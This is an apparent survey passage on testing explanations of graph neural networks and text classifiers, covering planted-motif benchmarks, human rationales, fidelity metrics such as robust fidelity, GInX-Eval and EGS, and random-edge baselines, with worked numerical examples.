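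The premise is that changing the rest of the graph shouldn't change the prediction if the explanation already contains the evidence for it. But the generator may put back evidence that the explanation left out. Suppose the explanation for the molecule with two identical toxic groups contains neither group, but the generator reproduces both. The proxy is then still toxic, so the explanation appears to work. The generator's training objective also treats edges as independent, so it doesn't directly reward closing a ring.

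In a comparison by Luo, Yin and colleagues, ProxyExplainer had an F1 score of 36.3 on a dataset of mutagenic molecules, against 51.7 for PGExplainer, which makes no correction for unfamiliar graphs. F1 combines the share of selected edges that are marked with the share of marked edges that are selected. The result suggests that a more natural graph doesn't guarantee a better explanation, though it comes from one dataset and the test was run by a team with a rival method. Chen, Salehi, Schafir and colleagues have since developed a theory of the gap between explanations and whole graphs, and combined the trained generator with other ways of optimising proxies (*Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, 2026).

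Soft masks also cause a problem for mixing. If the explainer gives a toxic group in graph $b$ a weight of 0.7, then $A_b-M_b$ leaves the group in the mixed graph at 0.3, where it can still affect the label. *Beyond Soft Masks* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a hard perturbation method called HPME. It uses graph pooling, which merges nodes into groups, to select a definite subgraph, and then replaces whole structures instead of blending edge weights. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on synthetic and real data. Hard selection should keep partly removed groups out of the mixed graph, but it can't supply a suitable replacement for the structure it removes, which is the harder problem for molecules.

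NICE changes the messages instead of the graph. It replaces part of each message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

$$\tilde m=\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

At $\rho=1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho=0$ it is pure noise. Because $\epsilon$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected squared length is $\rho\lVert m\rVert^2+(1-\rho)\lVert m\rVert^2=\lVert m\rVert^2$, so the message doesn't shrink on average. NICE then learns which messages it has to restore to recover the prediction. Luo, Yin and colleagues report average gains over the best competing method of 8.67 percent in recall and 7.57 percent in AUC on eight benchmarks.

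The next layer can still receive a weaker signal when each message is kept at full strength, because random messages partly cancel when added. Four identical messages add up to a vector four times as long as one of them, but four random vectors of that length typically add up to one about twice as long. Random messages are also unfamiliar to the network, even at the right length, so NICE preserves the strength of each message but introduces another difference from the training data.

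### When the model cannot be retrained

Counterfactual training and masked fine-tuning suit models that have not yet been deployed, because the model being explained can then be the one people use. If a model is already in use, retraining produces a second model, and an explanation of the second may not hold for the first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to retraining graph networks in *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures*, and add that retraining leads to misleading explanations.

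For methods that test many altered inputs, such as LIME, *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) proposes estimating how closely each altered input resembles the original data and giving the unusual ones less influence on the scores. Like mixing, proxy graphs and noise, this works with a fixed network, but it needs data from which to judge what is usual. It also helps little when every version without a certain part is unlike the original data. If every way of breaking a benzene ring gets a low weight, little evidence is left for scoring the ring's bonds.

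Researchers can still choose the removal operation. For BERT and RoBERTa, masking or blocking attention disturbs the model less than the alternatives, and for other models the check with random removal can guide the choice. It also helps to repeat the explanation with a second operation. If a word ranks first both when it is deleted and when it is replaced with a plausible substitute, its rank is less likely to be an artifact of either operation. If the two rankings disagree, it is safest to report both and describe each as the model's response to that particular change.

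## Testing explanations against planted or human-marked answers

Researchers can roughly check an explanation for a photograph against a box around the object, but a molecule or a citation network has no visible object to box. For graphs, they therefore build data in which a known structure determines the label, or take the structure from chemistry. For text, they ask people to mark the words that justify the label. Those structures or words form the reference explanation, and researchers score an explainer by how well it recovers them. The score is informative about the explainer only if the model uses those structures or words.

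### Planted motifs and chemical rules

BA-Shapes starts from a random graph in which new nodes tend to join nodes that already have many edges. It attaches five-node "houses" to this graph, each a square with a triangular roof, and then adds some random edges. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) provides a version in which the network predicts whether a node belongs to a house, and the house is the reference explanation. Tree-Cycles uses cycles attached to a tree in the same way, and BA-2Motifs uses one house or cycle per graph.

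For molecules, the reference answer is usually a set of toxic chemical groups. Agarwal and colleagues cut the mutation dataset MUTAG from 4,337 molecules to 1,768 by keeping only those whose label matches the presence or absence of five groups, including the nitro and amino groups. This makes the reference answer more credible but discards most of the molecules, including all those with more complicated chemistry. Other researchers use the name MUTAG for a set of about 200 molecules, so two results "on MUTAG" may not be comparable.

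Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) point out in *B-XAIC Dataset* that laboratory labels like these may depend on subtler factors than the known toxic groups. They avoid the problem by computing the labels from the structure. Their benchmark has 50,000 real molecules and seven yes-or-no tasks, which ask whether a molecule contains:

- boron
- phosphorus
- any halogen, such as chlorine
- an indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with a nitrogen atom
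- any of 480 patterns known to cause false alarms in drug screening (PAINS)
- more than four rings
- a ring of more than six atoms

The labels are certain because a rule produces them. It is still possible for a network to predict them in some other way.

### Scoring a match

Suppose a molecule has six bonds and the reference marks two of them. An explainer gives the marked bonds scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the others 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One way to score the match is to select the top bonds and measure their overlap with the reference. Agarwal and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of bonds in both sets by the number in either. With selected bonds $E$ and marked bonds $R$, selecting the top two gives

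$$J=\frac{|E\cap R|}{|E\cup R|}=\frac{1}{3}$$

Selecting the top three raises this to 2/3, so the result depends on the cut-off. AUC needs no cut-off because it is the fraction of pairs, each with one marked and one unmarked bond, in which the marked bond has the higher score. This is true of seven of the eight pairs here, so the AUC is 0.875.

AUC can be misleading in large graphs. If a graph has 1,000 edges and the two marked ones rank 11th and 12th, the AUC is 0.99, although someone who reads the top ten will find neither. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) reflects this better, at only 0.13. One way to compute it is to go down the ranking and, at each marked edge, take the share of edges so far that are marked, then average those shares. Plain accuracy is even more misleading than AUC, because an explanation that selects no edges still classifies 99.8 percent of them correctly.

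Some predictions have several valid explanations. Agarwal and colleagues compare an explanation with each acceptable answer and keep the highest Jaccard index, so the score depends heavily on which answers are listed as acceptable. For the molecule with two identical toxic groups, A and B, if the list contains A alone and B alone, an explanation that names only A scores 1 and one that names both scores 0.5. If the only acceptable answer is A and B together, the scores are reversed.

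A molecule without boron has no part to mark, so AUC is undefined. For these cases, Proszewska and colleagues count a molecule as passing if none of its atoms' scores is an outlier. A score is an outlier if it lies outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. The table shows results for atom scores on a GIN, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Passes when no pattern is present | AUC when a pattern is present |
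|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation (gradients) | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| PGMExplainer (a simpler stand-in model) | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The methods that were best at finding a pattern often highlighted atoms when there was no pattern. The contrast was sharpest for PGExplainer, which scores bonds. It had the highest bond AUC, 0.72, but only 2 percent of its explanations passed when no pattern was present. Both columns are necessary because an explainer that gave every atom the same score would get a perfect 1 in the first column but only 0.5 in the second.

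An explainer can fail in the first column even when it describes the network correctly. Proszewska and colleagues attribute many of the outliers to the network's output being more sensitive to some atoms than to others, even when none is relevant to the task. If the output is more sensitive to nitrogen than to carbon in molecules without boron, an explanation that shows this is faithful to the network but fails because it doesn't match the rule that produced the labels.

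### When the network uses something else

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) is about this kind of mismatch. Agarwal and colleagues take three pitfalls from it: redundant evidence, weak networks and answers that are trivial to find.

**Redundant evidence** means that the network needs only part of what the reference marks. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that either the square or the triangle inside a house was enough for the right prediction. A house has six edges. If the network relies on the triangle, an explanation containing only those three edges has a Jaccard index of 0.5, while one containing the whole house scores 1, even though half of its edges are unnecessary. Such a benchmark favours explainers that return complete shapes, whether or not the network uses every edge.

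A network that performs poorly may never have learned the rule that its explanations are tested against. On the indole task, Proszewska and colleagues' graph isomorphism network (GIN) had an F1 score of 98 percent, but a graph attention network reached only 67 percent. If an explainer fails to find the indole in the attention network, that is probably because the network doesn't recognise indoles reliably. Across the networks they tested, the correlation between a network's performance and the quality of its explanations was 0.80 for indoles and 0.93 for counting rings. It was close to zero for finding boron, which every network did well.

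A weak network can still get a high F1 score when most examples belong to one class. Proszewska and colleagues infer that poor explanations come from the explainers, because their GIN had an F1 above 92 percent on every task. On the large-ring task, its F1 was 93 percent when weighted by class size. But only 5.7 percent of the molecules have a large ring, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 92 percent. When both classes count equally, the GIN's F1 was 70 percent. The large-ring results are therefore weak evidence against any explainer. Proszewska and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only correct predictions, and the explainers' scores barely changed, but a network can classify a molecule correctly without using the ring.

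A **trivial answer** is one that an explainer can find without learning anything about the network. In BA-Shapes, naming the edges closest to a node will often recover much of the house motif it belongs to. A minimal safeguard is to compare each method with random scores, since a method may do little better. Agarwal and colleagues made this comparison on graphs from ShapeGGen, their own generator, selecting the top-scoring 25 percent of nodes for every method.

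| Method | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 |
| GradCAM (gradients) | 0.222 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 |
| Random scores | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 |

Three of these methods did worse than chance. Even SubgraphX's index of 0.324 is modest, since two sets of equal size with that index share about half their nodes.

Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid all three pitfalls, but their definition of the reference makes these numbers hard to interpret. The generator joins many small subgraphs, each containing a house, and a node's label depends on whether one or two houses touch its immediate neighbourhood. But the reference marks every house node within three steps of the node, because the network has three layers. An explainer that marked only the houses determining the label could score lower for omitting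 the others. Four of the 11 node features also correlate with the label, so a network could rely partly on those instead of counting houses.

Even a strong network trained on a hard task with two labels may learn to detect only one label's pattern and give the other label by default. For example, a network trained on BA-2Motifs could detect houses and label a graph "cycle" whenever it doesn't find one. The marked cycle then isn't the network's evidence for that label, so an explainer is right to ignore it.

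A network's architecture also influences which rule it learns. Ordinary message-passing networks have trouble counting cycles, so they may reach the right label another way, such as by counting the nodes with three neighbours. A reference that is right for one architecture can therefore be wrong for another.

### Human rationales

Text has no planted answer like the house unless someone adds one, so many tests rely on evidence marked by people. ERASER collects text datasets in which each label comes with such evidence, called a rationale. In its film reviews, annotators highlighted the passages that show whether the reviewer liked the film. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, turned these reviews into graphs to compare graph explanations with human rationales too.

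For an explanation that selects words outright, the usual score is F1. Suppose annotators mark four words and the explainer selects five, three of which are marked. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4, which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.6\times0.75}{0.6+0.75}\approx0.67$$

For explanations that give each word a score, Rathee and colleagues use AUPRC.

Scores against human-marked words measure plausibility because the annotators explained their own judgement, usually without seeing the model. Suppose an annotator marks "superb" in the review "Another superb film from Lopez", but the classifier relies on "Lopez" because it has learned that reviews mentioning the name are nearly always positive. An explainer that correctly picks "Lopez" gets an F1 of 0, while one that picks "superb" gets an F1 of 1 even though it misses the classifier's shortcut.

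Rathee and colleagues therefore object to calling agreement with human rationales "accuracy". They treat it as a measure of whether the model is right for the right reasons. This is a sensible use, but only if the explanations are already known to be faithful. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the model uses strange evidence or that the explainer is bad, and a high score could mean that the explainer favours words that people find striking.

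Annotators also differ in how much they mark. One person may highlight a single decisive sentence in a long review, while another highlights every sentence of praise. If a classifier relies on praise that the first annotator skipped, an explanation that shows this will lose precision even though it is correct.

### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

A better test controls what the model learns and then checks that it learned it:

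1. Plant a feature in the training data that predicts the label.
2. Train the model, then add or remove the feature in new examples to confirm that the prediction depends on it.
3. Run the explainer only on the examples that pass this check, and see whether it finds the feature.

For text, a researcher could insert a made-up word such as "zorvex" into some film reviews, label all of those reviews positive whatever they say, and train a model on the data. The researcher then inserts the word into 100 new negative reviews. Suppose the model's prediction changes to positive for 97 of them. The word must have caused those changes because nothing else in the reviews is different, so a good explainer should rank it first. The other three reviews have no known answer and should be left out. The researcher could also run the same test on a model trained on the original data. If that model's predictions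 change too, the cause may be that the word is unfamiliar.

In 2022, Bastings and colleagues proposed a protocol of this kind for text that plants words as shortcuts. They tested it on BERT and on LSTMs, an older type of language network, and found that some of the most popular attribution methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. They recommended repeating the test for each new combination of task and model, since success with one doesn't guarantee success with another.

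Rathee and colleagues use a similar design for graphs. They choose nodes that the network labels wrongly and connect each one to training nodes that share its true label. They call these added edges decoys. After retraining the network, they keep only the nodes whose predictions are now correct and check whether the explanations contain the decoys:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{N_{de}}{N_e},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{N_{de}}{N_d}$$

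Here $N_{de}$ is the number of decoys in the explanation, $N_e$ is the size of the explanation and $N_d$ is the number of decoys added. An explanation with eight edges that includes six of the ten added decoys has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6.

The switch in prediction is good evidence that the decoys mattered, and most planted-motif benchmarks have no such evidence. But it is only evidence about the decoys as a group. If three of the ten were enough to change the label, a short explanation naming those three would have a recall of only 0.3. Retraining alone can also change a prediction. Deleting the decoys from the retrained network's input, first together and then separately, would show which ones the prediction depends on.

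Proszewska and colleagues applied the intervention to real molecules. They replaced the marked atoms with carbon, kept the original labels and measured the network's F1 again. They left out the two ring tasks.

| Task | Original molecules | Marked atoms replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Phosphorus | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Halogens | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Indole | 99.3 | 8.6 |
| PAINS | 94.0 | 39.6 |

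For single atoms, this check is about as convincing as such checks get. The network also recognised boron, phosphorus and halogens almost perfectly in random combinations of atoms that couldn't exist as molecules, so it had evidently learned something close to the intended rule. If an explainer can't find the boron atom, the error is therefore in the explainer rather than the network.

Replacing an indole's ring atoms with carbon changes only the nitrogen, because the other eight are already carbon. The experiment therefore shows that the network needs the nitrogen, but it doesn't test the other eight atoms that the reference marks. The network must use some of the nitrogen's surroundings, since many molecules contain nitrogen but no indole, but it may not use all of them. An explanation that scored the nitrogen highest and every other atom equally would have an AUC of only 0.56. For PAINS,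 the network still recognised many of the altered molecules, either because the replacement left much of the pattern intact or because the network was using other evidence.

### From planted cues to natural evidence

A planted cue is usually strong and confined to one place, whereas evidence in natural data is often spread out. Suppose the word "zorvex" raises the log odds of "positive" from 0 to 6. Removing it lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, so leave-one-out is sure to detect the word. Suppose an ordinary review has the same log odds because 30 words each add 0.2. Removing any one of them lowers the probability by only about 0.0005. Removal could easily have side effects larger than this, so a method that finds every planted word might rank these 30 words almost at random.

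Proszewska and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. All their explainers did best on single atoms and worst on rings, where the evidence involves many atoms at once, although the network's own weakness on large rings explains some of the difference. They describe their benchmark as a unit test, which is a programmer's term for a check on one small, well-defined piece of behaviour. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, but there is little reason to trust an explainer on toxicity if it fails to find a single atom that the network demonstrably needs.

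Planted tests become harder when they use two words that matter only together, or several weak cues that each change the output slightly. The intervention then has to cover combinations as well as single cues, which soon becomes as difficult as computing the explanation.

Tortorella (2025) gets closer to natural data by searching real molecular datasets for motifs that distinguish one class from another and using them as proxies for the reference explanation. His OpenGraphXAI suite contains 15 datasets and code to generate more than 2,000 others. He chooses motifs that message passing can detect, which rules out references that no ordinary graph network could learn. But a network that can learn a motif may still rely on something else that occurs with it, so the intervention check remains necessary.

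Most real datasets have neither planted cues nor marked answers, so researchers have to rely on deletion and retention tests. Tan and colleagues found that a score combining the two tests ranked explanation methods in much the same order as the reference answers did on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of mutagenic molecules.

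## Testing graph explanations without known answers

For graphs, Fid+ is the deletion test and Fid- is the retention test, so a good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid-. Both tests work on any dataset and need only the network's outputs, but their scores are easy to misread.

### Fid+ and Fid- in practice

Each test has one version that uses probabilities and another that uses labels. Suppose removing an explanation from a molecule lowers the predicted probability of "toxic" from 0.95 to 0.55. The probability version of Fid+ is 0.40, but the label version is 0 because the network still predicts "toxic". Two papers that use different versions can therefore report very different Fid+ scores for the same explanations.

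Both scores also depend on the size of the explanation. Suppose deleting any bond in a molecule lowers the probability by 0.02. Three bonds chosen at random then have a Fid+ of 0.06, and 15 have a Fid+ of 0.30. An explanation consisting of the whole graph gets the best possible score on both tests, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*.

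The size of the explanations may account for a strange result from Amara and colleagues. They ran the retention test on several explainers and on an "Inverse" baseline, which marks every edge that the reference explanation leaves out. On the graphs of handwritten zeros and ones, Inverse scored best by far, although it is the worst possible explanation when judged against the reference. Amara and colleagues say that the out-of-distribution problem makes such results impossible to interpret. But they tested the baselines with all their marked edges and cut each explainer's output to ten edges. The reference marks about 24 percent of the edges in these graphs, so Inverse kept about 76 percent, which may be why the network's predictions changed little.

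A fair comparison uses the same number of edges from every explainer, but some explainers score only a few. If a method gives non-zero scores to five of a graph's 50 edges, a test that removes the top 20 percent has to choose the other five at random. Amara and colleagues recommend comparing methods at an explanation size that all of them can fill. They used cut-offs of 10 to 30 percent, close to the share of edges that the reference marks. BBBP has no reference, so they arbitrarily used 30 percent.

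Papers also use the names of the scores inconsistently. Most treat Fid+ as a measure of necessity and Fid- as one of sufficiency, but Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, write "fidelity+ (also called sufficiency)". Amara and colleagues, in an appendix, put the formulas that keep only the explanation under the heading "Remove" and the formulas that remove it under the heading for keeping. Their main text also subtracts the retention score from 1, so a high number there is good, whereas a high Fid- is bad.

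Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers that tested sufficiency, and mark 14 of them as having ignored the out-of-distribution problem. A reader can't tell from the label "sufficiency" alone whether a given paper removed the explanation or kept it. A report should therefore state which it did, as well as naming the score.

### Removing a tenth of the explanation

The deletion and retention tests can both give the network graphs unlike any in its training data. Zheng and colleagues address this by making smaller changes. Their deletion test removes only a random share of the explanation, and their retention test keeps the whole explanation and most of the rest of the graph.

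Let $R$ be the explanation, let $u$ be the probability of the label, and let $E_\alpha$ be a random selection that picks each edge with probability $\alpha$. The robust fidelity scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb{E}\big[u(G)-u(G\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb{E}\big[u(G)-u(R\cup E_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus R))\big]$$

Setting $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives the ordinary Fid+ and Fid-. Setting $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=1$ leaves the graph intact, which keeps the input in distribution but gives every explanation a score of 0. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$, and average over 50 random draws.

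For example, suppose an explanation consists of two edges. Losing either one lowers the probability by 0.4, and losing both lowers it by 0.6, so the ordinary Fid+ is 0.6. If the test removes each edge with a probability of 0.1, it removes exactly one of them with a probability of $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$ and both with a probability of 0.01. The expected fall is

$$0.18\times0.4+0.01\times0.6=0.078$$

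The input is more familiar, but the signal is about an eighth as strong. In 81 percent of the draws, the test removes neither edge and so provides no information. With 50 draws, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.02, which is large compared with 0.078. Averaging over many graphs reduces this error, so the score is better suited to comparing explainers on a whole dataset than to judging one explanation.

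If a molecule has 30 bonds and the explanation consists of two of them, the retention test keeps those two and, on average, about 25 of the other 28. The ordinary test keeps only the two bonds in the explanation.

Zheng and colleagues justify the smaller changes with a simple model of how a network becomes unreliable. In this model, the probability that the network agrees with the best possible classifier is

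$$\left(\frac{1}{d+1}\right)^{\delta}$$

where $d$ is the number of edges by which the input differs from the nearest typical graph, and $\delta$ controls how quickly reliability declines. If $\delta=0.5$, the probability is 0.71 after one edge has changed but only 0.19 after 28 have. Their proof that the new scores rank explanations correctly covers a limiting case with very large graphs and $\delta$ close to 0, so the experiments have to supply most of the evidence.

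Small removals work less well when evidence is redundant. Suppose a molecule has two identical toxic groups with two bonds each, and a group stops working when it loses either bond. An explanation that includes both groups has an ordinary Fid+ of 1. In each of the robust test's 50 draws, each group breaks with a probability of 0.19, and both break with a probability of only 0.036. There is about a 16 percent chance that no draw breaks both, in which case this explanation scores 0. An explanation that includes just one group always scores 0, so the test could give both explanations the same score.

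To check the fidelity scores, Zheng and colleagues made explanations of known quality. They started with the edges of the planted motif or, for MUTAG, of the known chemical groups, then removed up to 90 percent of those edges and added up to 90 percent of the others in the graph. They compared each score with the edit distance, the number of edges by which an explanation differs from the original. As this distance grows, Fid+ should fall and Fid- should rise, so the ideal rank correlation with distance is −1 for Fid+ and 1 for Fid-.

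| Network and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
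| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust scores were almost perfect in seven of the eight cases, while the ordinary scores often had the wrong sign. On MUTAG with a GCN, the correlation was −0.190 for Fid+ and −1.000 for robust Fid+.

The perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Because the new scores still depend on size, Zheng and colleagues calculated each correlation with the share of added edges held fixed, then averaged the results. Each correlation is therefore based on only six levels of damage, and each level is an average over many explanations. When the share of added edges is fixed, every missing motif edge raises the edit distance by one and shrinks the explanation by one edge, so simply counting the edges in each explanation would also have given a correlation close to −1. The ordinary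 Fid+ had the same advantage and still failed, so the new score is clearly better, but the experiment doesn't show how well it compares explanations of different sizes.

All the test explanations were also corrupted copies of the right answer. The experiment doesn't cover other kinds of mistakes that real explainers make, such as choosing a compact group of atoms next to the one that matters.

All the fidelity scores failed for GIN on Tree-Grid, where they improved as the explanations got worse. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the network may not rely on the planted grid, and the better scores for explanations without the grid could be correct. We can't tell from the correlation, because it measures agreement with the planted grid.

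### Fine-tuning the network or sampling around the explanation

Another way to reduce the mismatch between the altered graphs and the network's training data is to fine-tune the network on altered graphs, as Amara and colleagues do in GInX-Eval. They rank the edges of every graph with an explainer, remove the top 10 percent from the training and test graphs, fine-tune the network on the thinned training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the thinned test graphs. They repeat this in steps of 10 percent, up to 90 percent. The GInX score at each level is 1 minus the accuracy, so a high score means that the removed edges carried information the network couldn't recover from the rest of the graph.

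A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8}(1-t)\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big]$$

A 0.3 drop in accuracy adds 0.3 to the score if it happens when the first tenth of the edges is removed, but only 0.06 if it happens as the share removed goes from 80 to 90 percent.

Amara and colleagues validated the procedure on graphs with planted house and grid motifs. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed the uninformative edges first, which is good evidence that unfamiliar graphs distort ordinary deletion tests. With fine-tuning, removing those edges had no effect, but removing the planted motif made accuracy fall sharply after the first 10 percent.

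In the removal test, GradCAM, integrated gradients, leave-one-out, PGExplainer and RCExplainer (a method trained to find counterfactual explanations) removed edges that were less informative than randomly chosen ones. GradCAM and leave-one-out had been among the best methods on four of the six datasets in the retention test, so changing the test reversed their ranking.

However, on every dataset with a reference explanation except Benzene, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the reference explanation. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are correlated, so losing a few at random is enough to disrupt the pattern. A test in which random edges do as well as the reference explanation has little power to separate good explainers from mediocre ones. Doing worse than random is still a bad sign for an explainer, but doing no better than random may reflect the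 test's limitations more than the explainer's.

GInX-Eval shares two weaknesses with ROAR, the earlier test based on retraining. Both test a changed network, and in both the explanations can leak the label. Suppose an explainer always picks bonds around nitrogen atoms in toxic molecules and carbon bonds in harmless ones. After those bonds are removed, the fine-tuned network could recognise toxic molecules by their missing nitrogen bonds. Its accuracy would stay high, so the explanation would look uninformative.

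*F-Fidelity* (2025), a successor to robust fidelity, avoids this leak by fine-tuning the network once on inputs with random parts missing, without using any explanation. The test then removes random portions of the explanation, but never more in total than was removed during fine-tuning. In experiments with deliberately degraded explainers, it ranked them closer to their true order than earlier tests did. Those experiments were mainly on images, time series and text, so its value for graphs is less certain.

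OAR, a robustness test that Fang and colleagues introduced in 2023, holds the explanation fixed, makes random changes to the rest of the graph, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It does not change the network. It gives less weight to altered graphs that look unlike the original data. A simplified version, SimOAR, drops this weighting, which makes it much faster but slightly less accurate. OAR's logic is similar to that of robust Fid-, and it has a similar weakness. A larger explanation passes more easily because it leaves less of the graph to change.

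### Training a new network on the explanations

Another proposal is to test whether an explanation is useful for learning the task. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) reason that the true cause of a label should still predict it when the data change, while accidental patterns may not. They therefore train a new network to rely on the explanations and test it on a different kind of graph, such as heavy molecules after training on light ones.

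The training loss discourages the network from using the nodes outside the explanation:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{c}y_c\log\hat y_c+\lambda\sum_{v}\Big(a_v\sum_{c}\nabla_v\log\hat y_c\Big)^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $a_v$ is 1 for nodes outside the explanation and 0 for nodes inside it, and $\nabla_v$ measures how sensitive the output is to node $v$. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by which the guided network's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds that of an ordinary network. If the ordinary network's accuracy is 0.70 and the guided network's is 0.735, the EGS is 5 percent.

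Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. When they guided a graph attention network with the reference explanations, it scored between 0.01 and 10.58 percent, a positive score in all 32 settings of their main results. Most explainers also helped on MUTAG, though less than the reference explanations did, and one gradient method made the network worse in two of the four settings shown.

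These gains are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues tested each setting on three other splits of the data and reported the best of the three scores. If guidance had no effect and the three scores varied independently around zero, the best would still be positive seven times out of eight. Even by the reported scores, a GIN guided by the reference explanations did worse than an ordinary one in two settings on one of the molecular datasets.

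Many explainers scored exactly zero on TRIANGLE, a synthetic dataset with planted triangles, but we can learn little about the explainers from these scores. Before training, Zhang and colleagues reduce each explainer's output to its most common connected pattern and mark every occurrence of it. On TRIANGLE, the pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs nearly everywhere. In those cases, the procedure marked every node as important, so the penalty had nothing to act on and the guided network was the same as the ordinary one.

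EGS can also score a faithful explanation below an unfaithful one. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, an explanation that pointed to the snow would be faithful, but a new network trained to rely on snow would fail on wolves photographed in summer. An explanation that outlined the animal would score better but misrepresent the classifier. EGS therefore suits a chemist who wants to find the cause of toxicity, but not someone checking what an existing network relies on.

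The tests differ in which network they examine and how much computation they require.

| Test | Network examined | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fid+ and Fid- | The original | One run per graph for each score |
| Robust fidelity | The original | About 50 runs per graph for each score |
| OAR | The original | Many runs per graph, plus a way to judge which graphs are typical |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | One round of fine-tuning, then repeated runs |
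| GInX-Eval | Many fine-tuned copies | One round of fine-tuning per explainer and removal level |
| EGS | New networks | One training run per explainer, data split and repetition |

Comparing 12 explainers and three baselines at nine levels with GInX-Eval takes 135 rounds of fine-tuning for each dataset and network. Amara and colleagues propose using it to validate tests that need less computation, rather than for routine use.

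### Random edges as a baseline

A fidelity score means little without a random explanation's score for comparison. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) compared published explainers with random baselines on nine real datasets. The random baselines, particularly random edges, were as faithful as the published explainers and sometimes more so.

Their faithfulness score is a form of the retention test. It makes a set $K$ containing the node being explained and slightly altered copies of it, with small changes to its features or a few rewired edges. It then applies the same explanation to each copy and measures how much the output changes:

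$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u'\in K}\big\lVert f(G_{u'})-f(t(E,G_{u'}))\big\rVert_2$$

Here $f$ gives the network's probabilities for all the labels, $G_{u'}$ is the graph around a copy $u'$, and $t$ removes everything the explanation $E$ leaves out. A lower score is better. Using several copies guards against an explanation that works for only one exact input. But if a network predicts a node's label almost entirely from the node's own features, nearly any set of edges will preserve the prediction and get a low score.

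The strong results for random edges can therefore mean that the explainers are poor, that the network hardly uses the edges, or that the test can't detect the difference. Removing all the edges at once helps to separate these possibilities, because if the prediction barely changes, the network hardly uses the edges.

The random baseline also needs to match the explanations. SubgraphX returns connected subgraphs, so it should be compared with random connected subgraphs of the same size. Scattered edges could score worse because messages can't travel between them, which would make SubgraphX look good whatever it selected. Explanations can also change sharply after small changes to the graph that don't alter the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found this weakness especially in gradient-based methods.

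### When the tests disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025) that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another, so researchers can't treat the tests as interchangeable and choose whichever is easiest to run.

Suppose a network labels every molecule "toxic" unless it contains a certain protective group. For a molecule without that group, an explainer selects one arbitrary carbon bond as the reason for the "toxic" label. Keeping only that bond leaves the label unchanged, since a single bond doesn't contain the protective group. Removing random bonds elsewhere doesn't create the group either, so the explanation passes both the ordinary and the robust retention test.

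Now suppose the test keeps the carbon bond but replaces the rest of the molecule with parts of another one, as a metric from the 2025 paper does. If those parts include the protective group, the label changes to "harmless" and the explanation fails the test. Both results are correct, because deleting parts of the molecule tests whether the bond is enough when other parts are removed, while replacing them tests whether it is still enough when new parts are added.

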